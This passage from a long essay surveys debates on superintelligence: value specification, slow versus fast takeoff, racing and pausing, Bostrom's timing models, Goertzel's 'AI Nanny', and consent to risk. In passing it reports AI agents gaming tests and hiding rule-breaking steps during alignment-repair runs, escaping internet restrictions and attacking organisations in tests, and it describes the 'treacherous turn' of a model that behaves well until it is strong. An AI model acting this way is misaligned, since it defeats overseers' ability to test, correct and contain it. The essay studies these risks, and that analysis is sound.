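He also accepted a worse possibility, that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to include a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not alter it. But a judge might reject a future that people would later have been glad of, because even a good future would contain something shocking, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800.

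The programmers could shut the machine down before the final launch but could not steer it, and after the launch they would have no special role. The proposal thus allows the machine's aims to change indefinitely with no human check after launch. Whether predicted agreement counts as consent is a separate question. Yudkowsky did not explain how to build the machine, which he considered the harder problem.

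### The gradualist reply

All these precautions are for a machine that people may have only one chance to get right. If machines improve slowly, people can test the machines' aims and correct any mistakes. How well this works depends on how much a machine changes during each round of testing and repair. Suppose a round takes one month. If capability doubles every year, the machine will be about 6% more capable by the end of the round. If capability doubles every week, it will be about 20 times as capable, and the test results may no longer apply.

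In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) doubted that the change would be so fast or bring so much power. He pointed out that a faster computer only saves time, since a slower one can do the same work if people are willing to wait. He also noted that brains grew enormously before humans evolved without giving any animal comparable power over the world. Elephants have bigger brains than mice but don't control them, and a superintelligence might stand in the same relation to people.

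MIRI's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, objected that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom had not said that intelligence could be infinite or that building an intelligent machine would be easy. The objection is fair, but Davis's doubts about speed and power do not depend on those exaggerations.

Davis also thought teaching a machine ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI. A machine that could manipulate people would already need to understand what they consider moral, and he saw no great technical difficulty in getting it to follow those standards. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who have died, so that the machine could not influence their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

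This is a minimal standard, meant to prevent extermination and enslavement rather than settle everyday questions. Like Yudkowsky's proposal, it relies on predicting what people would think, but it deliberately leaves out moral progress. Davis said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided moral questions for itself. This preference is reasonable if the alternative is a machine that might conclude humanity deserves to die, but it is less attractive to people whom the morality of 1700 treated as property.

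The weaker part of Davis's argument is its assumption that a machine that understands morality will follow it, which the argument for deference also assumed. As a backup, Davis proposed an off switch that the machine could neither find nor block. But he also granted that something can always go wrong, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI systems had acted outside the limits meant to contain them during tests.

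In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that machines built and taught by people would not be random samples from all possible minds. The possibility of a mind that wants only paperclips is therefore little evidence that people are likely to build one. He thought literal-minded goals were a danger for some simple designs, and that a machine might absorb complex human values by living and working with people. He expected the gap between human-level AI and a singularity to be well under 16 years, so he was not counting on slow growth.

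Goertzel also rejected premise 2 as a description of real minds. Children become interested in new things as well as getting better at achieving the goals they were born with. He expected advanced machines to do the same, and thought their original goals would serve only as scaffolding for early growth. If he is right, a machine's original aims may not last, whether they are good or bad. He hoped that a cooperative machine would keep responding to people as it developed, which is plausible for a while but hard to guarantee once the machine no longer needs their help.

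In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected many groups to trade with one another and advance together. No machine would then be without rivals, so others could resist one with bad aims while people corrected its aims. This would protect people only if at least some of the powerful groups cared about them.

### Which steps need a fast takeoff

Slow growth weakens premise 1 the most. A machine that gains ability over decades is less likely to overtake everyone else, although its owners might still gradually gain a decisive advantage. Slow growth also greatly weakens the conclusion that an early mistake will last, because people would have many chances to correct it while the machine was still too weak to stop them.

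Premise 2 does not depend on speed. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has the same reason to resist a new goal whether it took ten days or ten years to become intelligent. While it is weak, its best strategy may be to behave well and wait. Bostrom calls the moment when such a machine acts on its real aims a "treacherous turn". Goertzel suggested experimenting with less intelligent AI systems to find out when this tends to happen. That would be worth knowing, but a machine waiting until it is strong enough may pass every test people give it beforehand.

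Human values also remain hard to write down. Slow growth lets people add what they left out, but only if they notice it is missing. A false utopia might be harder to recognize if it arrived over forty years, because each generation would compare its life with a world that had already lost something. By then, hospitals, courts and power companies might depend so heavily on the machines that replacing the machines' aims would be very expensive. People therefore still have to preserve their ability to make corrections, even if they do not have to get everything right at the start.

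### What happens when developers correct AI systems

AI developers now combine the two approaches. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for its Claude models. These documents describe in ordinary language how each company wants its systems to behave, and both companies have since revised them. A language model trained on human writing is much better than a Golem Genie at understanding what such a text means, which weakens part of Muehlhauser and Helm's argument. But the models still misbehave, and developers have to retrain them.

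Some of this repair work is now automatic. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that needed little human help to reduce several kinds of failure in language models, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The following month, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic asked how research on AI systems' aims and behaviour could keep up now that the systems were helping to build their successors.

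The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of AI agents ten kinds of failure to repair, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and invented claims. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each trial used about half an hour of training on one chip. Five agents shared their results and kept improving their methods for up to 48 hours.

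The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect one. If a model scored 60 out of 100 on honesty, for example, closing 85% of the gap would raise it to 94. They combined several tests so that a method got no credit unless it improved all of them, and they rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Training against a single test did not improve results on others. A model can do well on one measure of honesty without becoming more honest, which is a practical version of the problem with short moral theories.

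The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

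In an early follow-up experiment, a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored close to the released one on the ten failures, which cover only part of what the developers want from the model.

These findings support the gradualists' view that people can often change a trained model's behaviour after discovering a problem, without starting again and without a complete theory of human values. But none of the experiments tested a superintelligence that was trying to keep its aims. The researchers chose failures that existing tests could already measure, and a model that had learned to hide its aims might do well on all of them. The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower wording, "well-characterized", is more accurate.

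The agents doing the repairs also needed supervision. In 2.4% of 1,601 runs, the researchers caught them cheating, for instance by making training data that imitated the test or by hiding a step that broke the rules. The researchers excluded these runs, but other cheating may have gone undetected.

Automation could make correction faster as well as cheaper. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, so machine intelligence might have to grow very fast for this kind of correction to fall behind. Discovering a new failure and working out how to measure it may take longer, and people had already done both for all ten failures before the agents began.

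## Whether to hurry, delay or stop

Finding and repairing faults in an AI system takes time. Developers would have more time if they slowed down, but Vinge doubted in 1993 that anyone could slow the whole field.

### Whether competition rules out restraint

Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood and feared the danger. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding the research only ensures that someone else gets there first.

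This argument addresses whether superintelligence will come, but not when. Suppose ten groups could build one and nine stop. The tenth may still succeed, but it may take years longer without the others' discoveries, staff and money. How long restraint can last also depends on the cost of training. While a leading system costs a billion dollars to train, only a few companies and governments have to agree to hold back. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a system that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $1.4 million in six years. A ban that ignored research on algorithms would therefore get harder to enforce every year.

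Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought restraint was possible and necessary. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), he argued that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, and that small groups might be able to misuse them without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He rejected escaping into space because it would leave most people behind, and defensive shields because he expected them to be at least as dangerous as the things they defended against. He concluded that the only option left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

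His best precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would have made the country less safe. Treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. He cited nuclear weapons as a warning. The United Nations never adopted the Baruch Plan of 1946, which grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, and an arms race followed.

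Even the successes were partial. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a very large programme to develop them. Some restraint was meant to be temporary. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference the following year agreed on rules for resuming them. The pause gave scientists time to decide how to use the technology more safely.

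Joy expected the technologies he feared to be harder to restrain than bombs, because they had so many commercial uses. Inspectors have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. A nuclear test releases radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a computer training a dangerous AI system looks much like one training a harmless system. But the largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors could probably check a limit on those runs more easily than a ban on an idea.

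Other technologists replied to Joy within months. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the extropians' website, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) later argued that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example.

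Whether governments would race to build advanced AI depends partly on what they expect to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage. The doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it builds, and a government that doubts this has much less reason to race.

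A simple game with made-up numbers shows how much the doubt matters. Suppose that each of two states values winning at 100, losing at −50 and a global catastrophe at −1,000. If only one of them races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The expected values for one of the states are:

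| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −145 |
| It races | −10 | −129 |

Each state does best by doing whatever the other does, so a race is not inevitable, but neither state can safely stop unless it knows that the other has stopped. If the risk from a single racer were only 5%, racing alone would be worth 45. Each state would then want to race even if its rival paused, and Vinge would be right that a race is inevitable. If two racers together created a 20% risk instead of 15%, each would do better to pause whatever its rival did.

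*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold. The threshold depends partly on the gap in capability between the states. The paper sets the risk at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers that it describes as very uncertain. Governments act on the risk they believe they face, so a dangerous race could continue because they believed the risk was 5%.

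### What the pauses of 2026 showed

Two AI companies have since paused some of their work, which gave Vinge's claim a small practical test. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company announced that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

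In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got round the run's internet restrictions. It also said it would pause all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models used tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

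So a leading company can stop some of its work while its rivals continue, which the strongest form of Vinge's claim would not predict. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and all of these decisions came in a summer when the companies' own systems had visibly misbehaved. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September. A company that shelves a release also still has the model and might use it for research.

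Anthropic had also weakened its own commitments, in line with Vinge's reasoning about competition. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

A pause is risky even for a developer with no rivals, because the systems it has already built can still cause harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this risk with the risk from later development. Suppose that later development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that a month of safety research would remove a twentieth of it, or half a percentage point. The pause is then worth taking if existing systems create a 0.1% risk each month, but not if they create a 1% risk. In the simplest version of the model, the developer resumes exactly the path it had left. In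 practice, it may have more computing power when it restarts and could then move faster than before.

### Which danger to meet first

In 2003 Bostrom accepted something close to Vinge's claim. He wrote that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later, so people will have to take that gamble one day anyway. He also expected advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. Superintelligence could help prevent this, but he didn't think nanotechnology would similarly reduce the dangers of superintelligence. If people developed nanotechnology first, they would have to survive both dangers, but they might face only one if they built superintelligence first. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

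Bostrom gave no figures, but suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 20% risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the nanotechnology risk, the total is 20%.

The difficulty is that great care takes time. Suppose that waiting halves the risk from superintelligence to 10%. The chance of surviving both dangers is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the total risk is 19%. The slower route is now slightly safer, even though it includes an extra danger. If n is the risk from nanotechnology and s is the risk from building superintelligence now, waiting is better whenever it reduces s to less than

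(s − n)/(1 − n)

With these numbers, the limit is about 11%. If superintelligence removed only half the danger from nanotechnology, the limit would rise to about 16%, so waiting would be easier to justify. But if the two risks were equal to begin with, no amount of waiting would be enough.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends heavily on the claim that someone will build superintelligence eventually. If people could avoid ever building it, they would face only the 10% risk from nanotechnology, which is lower than either of the other totals. And he treated the two technologies as separate, but AI that falls short of superintelligence might make other weapons easier to build. In 2026 he worried that such systems could spread the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons. In that case, hurrying towards superintelligence could bring forward the dangers it was supposed to prevent.

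### Counting everyone who might ever live

The ordering argument compares risks but leaves out what is lost by waiting. In *Astronomical Waste*, another paper from 2003, Bostrom estimated that loss by counting the people who might live if humanity settled other galaxies. On his most conservative figures, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes about 100 trillion potential human lives.

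Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of its future, while extinction would lose all of it. By this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, even though each year of delay would be an enormous loss.

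*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* restates this argument, with a future population of far more than 10^23 people, and then disputes it. Anyone who thinks that failing to create a happy person is much less bad than letting an existing person die will also resist it. Successionists such as Sutton will resist it too, because they might value a future in which machines replaced humanity and settled the galaxies themselves.

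### Counting only people alive now

The result changes a great deal if only living people count. Let p be the risk that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it today, and m the share of people who will die of other causes during a year's wait. If developers launch it now, a person's chance of reaching the new era is 1 − p. If they wait, the person must first survive the year, which has probability 1 − m, and then survive a safer launch. Waiting improves the person's chances if it reduces the risk by more than

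m(1 − p)/(1 − m)

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. With the risk p at 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts p by more than about 0.6 percentage points, for example to 19.3%.

The formula assumes that a successful launch would end nearly all deaths at once and that a failed one would kill everybody. It assigns no value to the year of ordinary life people enjoy while they wait, because a successful launch is assumed to give them many more. It also leaves out everyone not yet born. If success cured only a few diseases, waiting would do much less harm.

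The same formula also applies to the view that counts future people, if m is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Here are the results for several values of m, with p fixed at 20%. The figures for the future of humanity and for the 80-year-old are only illustrative.

| What waiting puts at risk | Yearly loss (m) | Cut in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
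| The future of humanity | 0.01% | 0.008 points |
| A healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| The average person alive today | 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| An 80-year-old | 5% | 4.2 points |

An 80-year-old needs about seventy times as much safety progress as a 20-year-old to be willing to wait. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore have opposite interests in how soon it arrives.

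### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom (2026) returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and considered only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing, so not building it is also dangerous.

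His simplest model allows only two choices, launching immediately or never. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the risk that the launch fails, launching raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

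These limits do not tell anyone to accept a 97% risk if waiting would reduce it. Bostrom therefore adds safety research, which cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waiting times, among others:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
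| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Faster safety research can make the best wait longer or shorter. If research achieves almost nothing, there is usually little point in waiting for it, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and research makes slow but worthwhile progress.

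The short waits depend on a questionable simplification. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which he gets by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left. But people mostly die when they are old. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths next year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year.

This makes a large difference. In his model the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

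(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ is the death rate after it, and r is how fast safety improves. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's death rate gives a launch at a risk of about 19%. Starting from 20%, that takes 8 months. The actual death rate of 0.75% gives a launch at about 6%, which takes more than eleven years. This is slightly too long, because the people alive today would grow older and die at a faster rate. Still, anyone who quotes the 8 months should know how much of the hurry comes from the assumed death rate.

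For the same case, Bostrom's wait lengthens from 8 months to 2.6 years if people care less about the distant future (a discount rate of 3% a year). If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait disappears. If people value each extra year less the more years they already have, a wait of 1.1 years returns. Bostrom also calculates that if medical progress without superintelligence slowed ageing by 90% within five years, people would lose less by waiting 50 years than they would by waiting ten years today. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion completely.

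Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is when developers have a system they could launch but haven't yet used it widely. They could then test the real system, and perhaps get its help with safety research, so he expects unusually fast progress on safety for some weeks or months. In some of his scenarios, developers do better to hurry through the earlier stages and reach this one sooner, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

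The advice is sensible if the system is safe to study. A system that can hide its aims might pass the tests, and one that can break out of the test environment could cause a disaster before launch. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test. If much of the danger comes before launch, developers would need to slow down before they build the system.

Bostrom's model of safety tests leads to a more flexible rule, under which developers launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the model, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes a test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. Tests are also of little use if a company intends to launch regardless of the results.

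### What the life-years leave out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, responding in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to consider only living people. Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many readers that the distant future matters enormously, but this analysis excludes it. Häggström thinks Bostrom can deny recommending a reckless policy by saying he only calculated what one perspective implies, but that policymakers may still act on the calculation. He also complains that the paper never mentions consent.

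Bostrom had stated openly that he was counting only living people, and he left future generations for later work. In the online comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that this was the correct approach or the one he would endorse overall. The paper also denies that its models support any particular policy. These statements rebut the charge of concealment, but they do not resolve the worry about how people will use the paper. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, introduced the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

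Häggström's second objection is that people want other things besides more years of good life, and it applies even if only living people count. Many care about their grandchildren's children, or about humanity continuing at all. He suspects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since the young and the old care about each other, but he considers only relatives who are already alive.

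Average life expectancy also leaves out how the years are shared and whether anyone agreed to give theirs up. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then be about as good as never launching, though hardly anyone would call those outcomes equally good.

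### How a pause could go wrong

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Bostrom warns that efforts to delay AI could make things worse. Weak enforcement of a pause may shift the work to less careful companies or countries, while strong enforcement may create a system of control that outlives its purpose. If a pause comes too early, the public may lose patience before the real danger arrives, and a pause with no end date could become a permanent ban. An exemption for national security could push research into the military, where fewer people can see it. And if chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause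 ends.

These dangers are all plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is. Several depend on the kind of pause. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but would bring more of these dangers. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

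### A machine to hold back other machines

Goertzel had a more radical answer to the problem of enforcement. In his 2011 essay and a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he suggested building a limited AI system to prevent a singularity until people understood how to bring about a good one. He hoped this "AI Nanny" would meanwhile keep progress to something like More's surge.

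The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large number of robots. Goertzel wanted to give it these goals, among others:

- It should not change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
- It should help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods.
- It should prevent technologies that would stop it from doing its job.
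- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them.
- It should listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.
- It should hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technological progress and that destructive power keeps getting cheaper, while people are becoming less able to monitor it. He also thought that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch a singularity. His last premise was the value judgement that a permanent or very long restriction on technology would be undesirable. He disliked the idea of a Nanny and compared it to government, which he considered offensive but necessary.

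Bostrom's later model implies one advantage of Goertzel's proposal. If the Nanny abolished disease and involuntary death, living people would lose most of their reason to hurry, and taking another 200 years to think would do them very little harm.

But a machine able to do all this would already be extremely powerful. Goertzel called the Nanny mildly superhuman, yet suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. According to *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making one safe would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. The list of goals supports their objection. For example, to avoid doing what most people would oppose, the Nanny would have to predict people's informed opinions, which is a large part of coherent extrapolated volition.

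Goertzel answered a similar objection by arguing that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself, which the Nanny would not do. That makes the task easier, but how much easier depends on how much of the danger comes from self-improvement and how much comes from giving any machine the wrong goals and control of the world. Goertzel had no perfect solution to the second problem, and admitted that the Nanny might even misinterpret its instruction to keep an open mind.

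Handing over control could also be difficult. The Nanny has to suppress technologies that threaten its work, and a more intelligent AI is one of these until it is due to take over. Somebody would have to develop the successor under the Nanny's supervision and persuade it that the successor was ready.

Setting up the Nanny would require either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group installing it without asking everyone else. Governments that could cooperate that closely could perhaps agree to limit AI without a Nanny. Goertzel's best answer is that such an agreement might be impossible to enforce once small groups could build dangerous systems cheaply.

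### Slowing down together

Groups such as the signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had wanted a complete stop. In 2026 the debate turned towards slower development instead. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had ended an essay earlier that year with the words "We have no time to lose", and Häggström had criticized it as an argument for going faster.

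Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

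Other powerful people were opposed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can act alone when it sees a problem in its own product. Acting alone works less well when the danger comes from competition between companies, because a company that slows down for everyone's benefit loses customers to its rivals. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" AI.

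On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord can't be enforced in court. A few days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. As reported, neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

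The evaluators could still help companies check whether their rivals have stopped. In the game with two states, neither could safely stop without knowing that the other had stopped, and the same is true of companies. Evaluators working inside a company could see whether it had really suspended a training run and, if the company let them, tell its rivals. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators in, but not to slow down together if the evaluators find something alarming.

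## Consent: who may accept the risk for everyone

A few companies and governments decided on the pauses and accords of 2026, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill billions of people who had no part in those decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained in an October 2025 press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that technology companies were going ahead without "broad public consent".

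The complaint is that people who build superintelligence expose everyone alive, without their agreement, to a risk of death or of permanently losing any say over their own lives. On this view, the exposure itself is wrong, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm and even if the machine turns out to be harmless.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many people put the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. With a world population of about eight billion, that amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Only thousands of people research the most advanced AI, so each helps to impose this risk on roughly a million others. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that AI developers are trying to decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable,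 a question that calls for democratic deliberation.

### What agreement would require

People who demand consent may mean actual consent, democratic authorisation or hypothetical consent.

Actual consent requires every person at risk to understand the danger, to be free to refuse, and to agree. If 99.9999% of people agreed, about 8,000 would still refuse, and any one of them could block the project. Infants and people not yet born cannot agree at all. Requiring actual consent would therefore amount to a permanent ban.

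Democratic authorisation requires less than unanimous consent. Everyone bound by a decision must have an equal say in it, usually through representatives they can replace, but those who lose the vote still have to accept the result. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), legitimacy requires both expertise and "conditional authorization" within a community of relative equals. Voters can later withdraw such authorisation. For superintelligence, the community would have to be humanity, which has no parliament. The United States Congress, for example, answers to about 4% of the world's people. A widely ratified treaty would come closer to authorisation by humanity, although many of the governments signing it would not have been freely elected.

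Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two versions, by the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. In both, people choose the rules of a society before they know what position they will have in it. Harsanyi's choosers assume they are equally likely to have any position, so they pick the rules with the highest expected value. Rawls's choosers know nothing about the probabilities, so they pick the rules that make the worst position as good as possible.

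Suppose an ordinary life is worth 1, a life after a successful launch is worth 10, an early death is worth 0, and the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The expected value of launching is 8, compared with 1 for not launching, so Harsanyi's choosers accept. Rawls's choosers compare the worst result of each option, which is 0 if they launch and 1 if they don't, so they refuse. Rawls designed his rule for the basic structure of a society, so applying it to a single gamble goes beyond its purpose. But the example shows how easily someone could pick the decision rule that gives the answer they want and then claim that everyone would have agreed.

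### Testing the complaint against ordinary risks

Suppose someone points a revolver loaded with one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, but the gun does not fire. The stranger never finds out. Philosophers call this a "pure" risk imposition because it does no harm. Smith notes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that a bystander may use force to prevent such an act, and that it may be right to punish it, although it is hard to say which of the victim's rights it infringes. The most obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. If so, developers who launched a dangerous superintelligence could not excuse themselves by pointing out that everyone survived.

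The right cannot be absolute, however. Driving through a town slightly increases the residents' risk of death, and heating a house with coal pollutes the neighbours' air. If each person could veto every such risk, people would constantly block one another and create what the encyclopedia entry calls a "society of stalemates". The right could be limited to risks above a minimum probability, but traditional theories of rights give no guidance on where to set that minimum. They set none for the size of a harm, since, as Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974, they count stealing even a penny as a violation.

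The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks what can override it. A greater benefit to somebody is not enough, because a factory could then endanger its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere. Requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk is too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, so that others may drive near me because I may drive near them. I may also have to put up with fumes from a factory whose products I never buy, while other people put up with fumes from the factory that supplies me. But such a system could still be unfair, for instance if one class did all the dangerous jobs and received little of the benefit. His final rule permits a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking"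 that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

A developer could argue that superintelligence meets this standard because it might cure diseases and make everyone richer. That is a serious argument, but a large total benefit would not be enough, because each person would have to gain on balance and receive a fair share. The exchange of risks is also very uneven at present. A farmer in Bangladesh faces the same risk of extinction as an AI researcher in California, but does nothing that exposes the researcher to a comparable danger.

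Superintelligence also differs from driving in the size of the risk. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, roughly one person in 7,000. A 10% risk of death equals about 700 years of road deaths at that rate. Hansson reports that most proposals for an acceptable risk of death lie between one in a million and one in 100,000, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He warns that these figures describe what people accept and are not objective limits, but a 10% risk is a thousand times higher than one in 10,000.

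Extinction is also irreversible, which undermines a common defence of taking risks for larger expected benefits. If a seat-belt law reduces the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, the government can be fairly sure that about a hundred more people will survive each year, because chance averages out over many accidents. Hansson points out that nothing can average out a nuclear war, and the same is true of extinction by AI, because nobody would be left to benefit from the gambles that went well.

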